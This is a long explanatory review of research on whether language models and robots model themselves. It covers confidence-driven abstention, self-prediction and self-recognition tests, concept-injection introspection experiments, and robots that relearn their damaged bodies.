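*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence causes it to abstain. The researchers gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions made from SimpleQA and recorded the probability of each chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer.

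GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of abstention than question difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different positions, so its confidence evidently carried information beyond how often it gets a question right. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

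GPT-4o wasn't very selective about which questions it skipped, though. Its accuracy was 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.90), so abstaining only on its least confident answers should have produced a much larger gain.

For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and compared its activations when it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with its activations when it only slightly preferred one. The difference gave them a direction, which they added to or subtracted from Gemma's activations on new questions. Gemma's abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

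This shows that something inside the network controls abstention, but it may not be an estimate of whether the answer is right. The direction comes from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so adding it could make the model answer without changing that estimate. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure includes the probability of the abstain option, which is almost the outcome they want to explain. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions Gemma had declined when pushed toward low confidence were not much harder for it than the ones it had answered.

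*Nudgeability* (2026) tests for a related weakness in reasoning models that can delegate problems to a tool. It adds expressions of confidence or doubt and checks whether the models then delegate more of the problems they fail alone and fewer of those they can solve. One control attributes the same expression to the model, an observer, a reviewer or an expert, to see whether the source matters. Another replaces the tool with a free and perfect oracle, because a model might avoid an ordinary tool to save effort. The paper concludes that the models follow these expressions without tracking their own competence.

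### Avoiding an answer it can't see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, which is different from judging whether that answer is probably right. The model sees a question from the baseline test and a message that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The prompt doesn't show that answer, but the model has to give a different one. To succeed, it could work out what it would normally answer and then choose something else.

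Models also change some answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a control in which the message says that the earlier answer was "lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (100% − change rate in the control)

For example, if a model changes 40% of its answers in the game and 20% in the control, its score is 20/80, or 0.25. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1. Many of the newer models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

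A model could also change its answers without predicting them. It might choose at random, pick an implausible option or make its choices noisier. Ackerman checked these explanations in the models that return token probabilities:

- If a model chooses at random, its new answers should be right no more often than chance on questions it originally got wrong.
- If it picks implausible options, it shouldn't favour the option that was its second choice at baseline.
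- If it adds noise, its probabilities should be more spread out than they were at baseline.

On both sets of multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had higher change rates that none of these strategies could explain. Grok 3 failed the noise check on both sets. On the short-answer questions, Grok 3 sometimes volunteered what it would have answered when it delegated, and for factual questions this often matched its baseline answer. Yet it didn't change its answers more in the Second Chance Game, so it could apparently produce its usual answer but didn't use it to avoid repeating itself.

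The three checks don't exclude a simpler explanation. A model told that an answer was wrong may infer that the obvious option is wrong and choose the next most plausible one. An evaluator could test for this with a generic-subject control, in which the message says that a student gave the wrong answer. If the model avoided its own baseline answer just as often, its success wouldn't depend on knowing that the earlier answer was its own.

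A model that avoids its own answer by simulating it should have the most trouble when it is unsure, because the simulation might produce a different answer. Ackerman found instead that models were more likely to change the answers they had been unsure about. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on both games that covers fewer models, found the opposite. Until someone explains this difference, the link with uncertainty can't show much about how models avoid their own answers.

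### Knowing that things may have changed

Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) describes another game, in which the model has to act on its own ignorance. It plays a character in a room where people put objects into containers and move them. In one scenario, the character sees an object go into a bag and then leaves the room while a teammate stays. The model must soon name what is in the bag. It can ask the teammate, which loses it half a point, or pass without losing points, and a right answer earns one point. In a matching task, the teammate leaves and the model has to decide whether to tell the teammate about a change.

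Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance (50%) at recognising when it should ask. The newest models matched people at recognising when the teammate needed to be told. With written reasoning, some models reached human level on both tasks.

The scoring may partly explain this gap. Asking guarantees the player 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, provided the teammate answers truthfully. Passing is worth *p*, the probability that the object is still in the bag. So a player who thinks it is more likely than not still there should pass, even if she knows her information may be out of date.

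But the models also did badly when the game had no penalties. Ackerman asked six of them questions with one-word answers about what each player knew. They were right 95.0% of the time about the teammate and 61.5% of the time about themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% and 52.5%. When he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, average accuracy on the self-knowledge task was 91.9%, so the models could follow the rules and choose a suitable action.

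This game tests whether a model applies to itself a rule it applies to others, that people who leave a room miss what happens there. It doesn't test whether the model can monitor its internal states, because the story contains everything the model needs. An agent that stops work overnight needs the same rule. If a colleague can edit a file while the agent is inactive, the agent should reread the file before relying on its memory of it.

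### The mirror test

The best-known test of self-recognition in animals also avoids language. The psychologist Gordon Gallup (1970) gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days, then anaesthetised them and painted red, odourless marks on an eyebrow and an ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror back, and then they touched them repeatedly. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror didn't do this, and neither did the macaques he tested.

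The mark is new and the chimpanzee can't feel or smell it, so a change in behaviour in front of the mirror shows that the animal uses the image to find the mark on its own body. It doesn't show that the chimpanzee knows anything about its memory or abilities, since it might pass just by noticing that the image moves whenever it does. A failure is also hard to interpret, because an animal may see the mark and not care about it. Macaques usually fail the mark test without special training, yet Hampton's rhesus monkeys, which are macaques, could tell when their memory was poor. We can therefore infer little about an animal's result on one of these tests from its result on the other.

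### Recognising one's own text

In the text version, a model sees several passages and has to pick the one it wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do this better than chance without special training. Davidson and colleagues (2024) had models write questions that would help them recognise their own answers, but found no general ability to recognise them. The models tended to choose whichever answer they considered best.

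A model that always claims the better answer as its own can score well without recognising its own work. If its answer is better than the alternative in 70% of pairs, it will be right 70% of the time. To test for this, an evaluator can include pairs in which independent judges prefer the alternative. A model that recognises its own work should still choose its own answer.

A model's ability to recognize its own writing style can also be evidence of a self-model. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could distinguish its text from text written by people, but the base version couldn't. Their evidence suggested that the chat model relied on experience with its own outputs from its additional training. However, a model could separate its text from a person's by knowing only what chatbots generally sound like, so the comparison texts should include some from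 similar models. As in cross-prediction, another model should also try to identify the author after seeing examples.

Familiarity is harder to remove. A model usually generates text to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to be predictable to it. It could therefore claim any predictable passage as its own, including a common proverb. Research on models as judges has found that they tend to rate predictable text more highly whether or not they wrote it. To test for this, an evaluator can add predictable passages by other authors and unusual passages that the model wrote at a high temperature. If the model claims the predictable passages and rejects its own unusual ones, it is responding to familiarity.

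More recent work still finds signs of self-recognition. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models recognise and react to their own outputs after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) examines recognition across personas and treats the assistant character as the reference point. Personas raise a problem that doesn't arise when testing chimpanzees. If the same network writes one passage as a helpful assistant and another as a pirate, the evaluator has to decide in advance whether both count as the model's own. A model that denies writing the pirate passage may be correct if "own" refers to the assistant character, even though the same network produced the text.

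*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) avoids the confounds of style, familiarity and quality by keeping the text the same. Its test is a guessing game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a secret number. In one message, a player claims to be the setter and states how many guesses the other player has. The conversation attributes this message either to the model or to the user. The model then takes its turn, and the test measures how often it plays as the setter. Since the words are identical, any difference has to come from the attribution.

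A control replaces the model's turn with a question about how many guesses the other player gets. The model should answer correctly in both versions, which would show that it can use the message whoever sent it. The analysis includes only games that pass a preliminary check. In eight trial games, the model has to play as the setter at least half the time after its own message and at most a quarter of the time after the user's. Because this check selects cases in which the model already treats the two versions differently, the analysis can't show how common that is among models. The conversation also labels the writer of each message, so a model could pass by following the label even if it couldn't recognise its own message without it.

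## Can a model notice a change in its own internal state?

Suppose a model says it is thinking about bread. An evaluator can't check this without knowing the model's internal state, which the text of the conversation doesn't reveal.

Even when a test is scored against a model's activations, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model read them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They labelled each description by where the model's activations fell along a direction that separated ethical violations from harmless acts. After seeing enough labelled examples, Llama could predict the labels of new descriptions. It may have done so by reading its own activations, or by working out that one label went with wrongdoing.

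Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before they computed the direction. The new labels still came from Llama's activations but no longer matched a recognisable topic, and accuracy fell almost to what a model would score by always choosing the more common label. They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B placed 48% of cases in the correct one of three groups. A simple classifier got 57% right using only the numerical representations of the words "France" and "Rome" before the network's first layer processes them.

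These results show that labels taken from inside a model can often be predicted from its input. They don't prove that models can't read their activations, since a model might be able to read some directions but not an arbitrary one. Experimenters rule out prediction from the input by changing the activations and leaving the text alone, so the text contains no clue to the change. They also know what they added, where and how strongly.

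### How concept injection works

The usual method is concept injection, which Konrad used to test reports about emotions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test whether a model can detect the injection itself. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models in the study. The test has five steps:

1. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the answer begins. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a vector, *v*, that stands for bread.
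2. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials, a program changes the activations *h* at that layer to *h* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength of the injection. It does this from just before the question until the end of the answer.
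4. On control trials, the program adds nothing.
5. Another language model grades the answers. A hit is a coherent answer that reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then names it correctly. Claiming to detect a thought on a control trial is a false alarm.

The order within the answer matters because the injection also pushes the model to write about bread. If the model mentioned bread first, it could infer the injection from its own words.

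A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of injection trials. It made the same claim on 42% of control trials, with no injection, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected.

### What Claude models detected

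Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 scored a hit on about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the network). None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials.

When the injection was too weak, Opus 4.1 usually reported nothing. When it was too strong, the answer became mostly about the concept. For example, after a "dust" injection, the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes a concept affected the answer without the model detecting it. After an "ocean" injection, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

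To check whether the hits occurred because an injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no. Yes answers didn't become more common. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought because that gives it a chance to talk about the concept. When invited to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials. Explaining the experiment in the prompt made a large difference, though. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

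Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state. A model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because training taught it the phrase.
- **Internality:** the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
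- **Metacognitive representation:** the network registers the fact about its state before putting it into words. If an injection makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the word may come directly from the injected impulse.

The injection test checks accuracy, grounding and internality fairly directly, but it provides only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation. To answer yes when asked about an injected thought, the network has to do more than produce the word "bread", though Lindsey acknowledges that this doesn't demonstrate that the network has a metacognitive representation.

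Lindsey also tested whether a model uses information about its earlier state in a more natural task, judging whether it meant to give an answer. He asked Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the answer an accident. If he had injected "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, didn't have this effect.

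The conversation looked the same in every case, so the model's judgement depended partly on its activations before the answer. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests the two abilities use different mechanisms.

### An injection or an unusual prompt?

Singh and colleagues point out that on every injection trial, someone has altered the model's activations and the model is in an unusual state, so a correct report could depend on either. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept with sentences such as "You are obsessed with olives", without any injection. They used models with public weights because only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations.

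At first, the models could choose only between an injection and no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some injections and raised few false alarms, as in Lindsey's results, but they also often reported an injection on the gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the ordinary control trials, 10.9% of the injection trials and 48.5% of the gaslight trials.

If a model can only answer that an injection happened or that nothing did, calling a gaslight trial an injection isn't clearly wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered under one of the two wordings they tried.

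| What the experimenters did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama clearly reacted to the injections, but it gave the prompt as the cause almost as often as it reported an injection. With the other wording, it performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

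This is good evidence that these models don't recognise injections as injections, but weaker evidence that they can't detect anything internal. Llama missed more than half of the prompt manipulations even though the text was in plain view, so it may simply have been bad at the task. In addition, injection in the main experiment worked best at layer 2 of Llama's 80 layers. A change that early may be hard to distinguish from a change in the input, and Lindsey's best results came from much later in the network.

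Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer with a different task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt contains ten labelled words, and a program injects a concept into the activations at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the affected word or "none". Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't use its own output as a clue, and grading doesn't require another model.

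Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. When Zou and colleagues replaced a listed word with the concept word itself and injected nothing, the models rarely pointed to it. The models also did worse than chance when the injection was a random vector of the same size. So neither a changed word in the text nor the size of the disturbance explains their success.

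But the word "bread" in a list of unrelated words is hardly strange, whereas the gaslight prompts pushed a model strongly towards one topic. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy on other concepts would probably be lower.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

A hit requires the model to detect an injection and name the concept, but it may do these two things in different ways. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect only that something unusual has happened. The injection then pushes the model to write about the concept, so it sometimes names it correctly without having detected which concept was injected.

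Researchers injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. The figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If detection depended on the content of the injection, wrong guesses should often be close to the injected concept, such as "toast" for "bread". When Lederman and Mahowald left out "apple", Qwen's remaining guesses still tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

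They also tried to improve identification without improving detection. They replaced the "Ok." with which the model acknowledges the instructions in the standard prompt with the injected concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, correct identification rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection also rose, by up to 11.4, so the test only partly separated the two. Identification fell sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began its answer. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their behaviour after the fact. On this view, the model detects that something happened and then makes up what it was.

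Lederman and Mahowald's control questions show that some apparent detection is a tendency to say yes to this kind of prompt. At many layers, the models claimed that another model had received an injection as often as they claimed to have received one themselves. Even at a setting where this problem was small, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real. Simple factual questions, such as those Lindsey used, wouldn't have revealed most of this bias.

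#### Asking after the injection has stopped

A model stores intermediate results from text it has processed and reuses them when it processes later text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether a model can detect an injected concept after the injection stops. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first two messages of a conversation, which they had written in advance. They then removed the vector, so that only the stored results carried information about the injection, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

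With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The probability hardly changed for questions with an obvious answer, but it shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Part of the effect may therefore come from uncertainty.

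The researchers also tested whether the network still contained information about which of nine concepts they had injected. The model had to choose from a numbered list in a new random order, so a lingering tendency to write "death" wouldn't directly produce the right number. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits of information. Readings from late layers gave 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 with the document. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the readings identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread".

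The content of an injection can therefore survive after the injection stops. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's argument that such readings show a lasting effect and not recognition, a limit that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept. The model also identified injected content best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance. And it detected injections about as well when a prompt wrongly claimed that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights as when the prompt correctly described an injection. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that models can't tell what kind of manipulation has occurred.

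### How the signal reaches the answer

A model may have information about an injection without showing it in its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final few layers.

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, found a possible cause in the trained version of Gemma 3 27B. They identified "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the model to answer "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, respond weakly to disturbances in particular directions. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes".

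When Macar and colleagues reset the most important gates to their normal values during an injection, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they started the model's answer with a claim of detection, the same reset lowered its rate of correctly naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detection and identification.

The circuit does more than bias the model towards "yes" along a single direction. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected both the difference and its negative. If detection depended on a single direction, the model should detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both in 23.3% of the pairs.

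Zou and colleagues looked for a mechanism in attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between positions in the text. In each model, they found 32 middle-layer heads that affect whether it reports an injection, and one or two later heads that help select the position. To test this division, they gave the two groups signals from separate runs, with injections at different positions. The models named the position from the later heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials, and the position from the middle-layer heads' run on only 3% to 5%.

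Macar and colleagues found their features with a separately trained approximation of parts of the network, which may not match the real computation exactly. Zou and colleagues also found one mechanism for reporting a change and another for specifying what it was. Their finding is significant because they worked with the models' own heads.

#### Training a model to answer no

The ability to detect injections seems to come from post-training. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its weights from each stage of training. The model first distinguished injections from control trials after a stage in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on good answers alone didn't produce this ability.

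Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts, which prevents false claims but also some true ones. Some of the Claude versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests also gave many false alarms in Lindsey's test.

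A "no" is therefore poor evidence that the network has no signal. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters in several ways while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether their computation had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing (AUROC 0.5007). Yet in two of the models, simple classifiers could detect the alteration from the activations with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%, and a model fine-tuned to detect it did so almost perfectly. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration (AUROC 0.647).

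Zou and colleagues' models are in the same size range, so size alone can't explain why they did better. The models chose from fixed positions in a short list, and the experimenters had selected concepts that worked well. The prompt also matters, and its effect varies by model. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### What a correct report can't settle

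Researchers broadly agree that an injection can cause some models to give a correct report that they couldn't have based on the text. They disagree about whether the computation behind that report is second-order, meaning that it represents the model's own processing.

Singh and colleagues show that a detector can be reliable without monitoring anything in the second-order sense. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds a threshold. If injections always make the activations larger, the rule gives accurate reports that depend on the internal state and not on the text. But it responds only to a number, much as a thermostat's metal strip bends when it gets warm. A mechanism that represented the model's processing could give the same reports, so better accuracy wouldn't show which of the two a model has. Singh and colleagues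 acknowledge that success in the three-way test wouldn't show this either.

The mechanisms found so far are more complicated than this rule. The gates respond to disturbances in many directions, and a random vector of the same size didn't work in Zou and colleagues' task. That makes a simple size threshold unlikely, but a complicated detector of unusual activations could still be first-order.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. Using Lindsey's criteria, they call the detection of an internal change introspective if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. In their models, when the middle-layer heads behaved as if nothing had been injected, giving the later heads the injection's location didn't fully restore the report, so the injected signal isn't simply translated into an answer. Pearson-Vogel and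 colleagues claim only that their model can report an intervention, and say they haven't shown second-order monitoring. Part of the dispute is about what "introspection" should mean, and more experiments won't settle that part.

Other experiments could still help. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether a signal that supposedly means "my processing is abnormal" appears with different kinds of abnormality. Researchers could also test whether the signal merely tracks its usual cue, for example by producing large activations without an intervention and intervening without making the activations larger. If the signal represents the model's processing, other parts of the network should use it, for instance to lower the model's confidence or change what it does next.

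This last test matters most for an agent. An experimenter could disturb the activations of the invoice-reading agent while it works, without mentioning injections, and see whether it asks for more checks on the invoices it then misreads. To pass, the agent would also have to ask for fewer checks after an equally large disturbance that causes no errors. Lindsey's experiment with the forced word is the closest to this so far, because the model used its earlier state to decide whether to stand by an answer.

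## Changing the agent and removing its self-model

An injected vector disturbs a model only while it is present. Agents also change in lasting ways, for instance when an owner replaces a tool or retrains the underlying model, and the self-model then has to update to stay accurate. A tester can make such a change on purpose and check whether the self-model updates. The tester can also remove the self-model and see what the agent does worse, which tests whether the agent uses it.

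### Robots that learn their own shape

Robots are good subjects for testing whether a self-model updates, because anyone can measure a robot's body and compare it with the model. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that a robot can't observe its own body from outside, as it does other objects. It has to infer its shape from sensor data.

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson (2006) built a four-legged robot that did this. It had eight motorised joints and started without a description of how its parts fitted together. It learned in cycles of three steps:

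1. The robot moved its joints and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A program searched for 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body that could explain the recorded tilts.
3. The program looked for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most, and the robot made that movement next.

After 16 cycles, the program used the most accurate candidate to work out how to walk forward. Choosing movements by disagreement among the candidates is a simple form of curiosity, and the program identified the body plan correctly more often this way than with the same number of random movements.

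The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its existing self-model, the robot repeated the cycles, found that a leg had become shorter, and used the revised model to produce a different gait. At this stage the program could change only the lengths of the limbs, so the researchers had already narrowed the search to roughly the right kind of damage, but they did not specify which leg had changed.

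Later robots learned self-models from cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained a self-model of a small robot arm on video from a single camera. For any set of joint angles, it predicts which points in space the arm will occupy. When they replaced one link with a bent one, the camera images stopped matching the predictions, which revealed the damage. Retraining on images of the bent arm made the predictions match again. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes an extra step that identifies the kind of damage. The robot finds the joint angles that best explain the camera images and compares them with the angles it commanded, so a stuck motor would make the two differ. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), a damaged robot keeps walking with its old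 gait and uses only its motion sensors to work out what has happened to its legs.

All these methods assume that the robot knows which body in view is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The humanoid learned to pick out its own body by finding the one whose pose matched its joint readings at each moment. It was right more than 99.5% of the time, even in simulated scenes where the other body was an identical robot. It then learned a self-model from the images it had labelled as itself, and used the model to touch a small lamp in 44 of 50 trials.

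Chen and colleagues tested how much the labels mattered by swapping some of them, so that the robot learned partly from the other body. The overlap between the predicted body and the real one (1 is perfect) fell from 0.902 with correct labels to 0.867 with a tenth of them wrong and 0.107 with half wrong. The self-model's accuracy therefore depended on information about this particular body. The generic-subject control tests for the same kind of dependence in a language model's statements about itself.

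### Looking right and moving right

Hu and colleagues measured recovery by how well the self-model predicted images of the arm. A newer experiment shows why that measure may not be enough. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) compared two self-models of a simulated arm with seven joints. The models differed only in where they placed the axes around which the joints turn. One model's axes came from images, and the other's came from measurements of how the tip of the arm moved.

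| | Axes from images | Axes from measured movement |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting where the tip is | 34.19 mm | 2.49 mm |
| Average error the model calculated for its own reaching | about 0.03 mm | about 0.03 mm |
| Average error when the arm reached for a target | 7.636 mm | 2.280 mm |

The two models produced almost equally good pictures, which differed by 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. The ranking reversed when Chen and Tan changed the background from white to black. The models' own calculations could not have revealed the problem either, since both implied that the arm would land almost exactly on its target.

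But better prediction doesn't guarantee better action. On a real arm, Chen and Tan compared a calibrated standard model with a self-model built by the movement-based method. The self-model predicted the tip's position more accurately, with a median error of 6.4 mm against 11.7 mm. But on the 12 targets that the arm could reach for with either model, it came closer with the standard model (4.8 mm against 6.0 mm). This may be because the two models used different programs to turn a target into joint angles. A tester should therefore measure prediction and action separately.

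#### Recovery without an updated self-model

A robot can also recover from damage without revising its self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes robots that model their changed bodies from robots that search directly for actions that still work. The six-legged robot in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) falls between the two. It keeps a simulation of its undamaged body, tries some movements, and learns which ones have the same results in reality as in the simulation. It then avoids the others, most of which need the broken leg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that this approach uses a self-model of the undamaged robot, whereas Bongard and Lipson's approach kept updating the self-model.

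Watching the two robots limp away wouldn't show which had revised its self-model, but asking each for a prediction would help. Bongard's robot could predict how its body would tilt if it put weight on the shortened leg, whereas the six-legged robot would have learned only that its simulation was unreliable for such movements.

### Language models with new preferences

The closest equivalent for a language model is to fine-tune it to behave differently and then ask it to describe itself. Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced this method. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the settings Betley and colleagues used, in which the training examples show risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. No example describes the model as a risk-taker. When later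 asked about their attitude to risk, with no examples in the context, the models described their new tendency with significant accuracy.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report something more detailed. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of decision involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats, each with a random weight between −100 and +100. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

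Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data. They then measured three things:

- **The weights the models used.** They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and calculated the weights that best explained these choices. The results correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.
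- **The weights the models reported.** In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they were weighing each attribute. Their answers correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50.
- **The weights the original models reported.** Without the fine-tuning, the same questions produced correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result.

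A further round of training, on correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

This is good evidence that a change in a model's behaviour can carry over into its reports without anyone describing the change to it. It is weaker evidence of a self-model, because the preferences belong to characters such as Macbeth and Thor. Someone who read 50 of Macbeth's choices could also estimate what he cares about, and the models may have learned facts about 100 characters in much the same way. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected. Cross-prediction by a second model would help settle that question.

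#### One push for both the choice and the report

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a network that would make a model report its new tendency. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. The smallest possible adapter, placed in a single layer, was enough. Models fine-tuned this way to take risks described themselves as risk-taking in 100% of their answers, and models trained to write insecure code reported doing so in 85%. Adding one fixed vector to the activations worked about as well as the adapter.

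This suggests a simpler explanation for some of the reports. One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that pushes the model towards risk could make it both choose the gamble and answer "risk", without the model using any information about its choices. The report would then change whenever the behaviour did, because the vector causes both. A tester could check this by asking the fine-tuned model what a cautious accountant or another AI assistant would prefer. If it now answers "risk" for everyone, its report is weak evidence about the model itself.

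Plunkett and colleagues' models had to report 500 different weights, so a single push towards one word can't explain their results as easily. The two studies may therefore involve different mechanisms.

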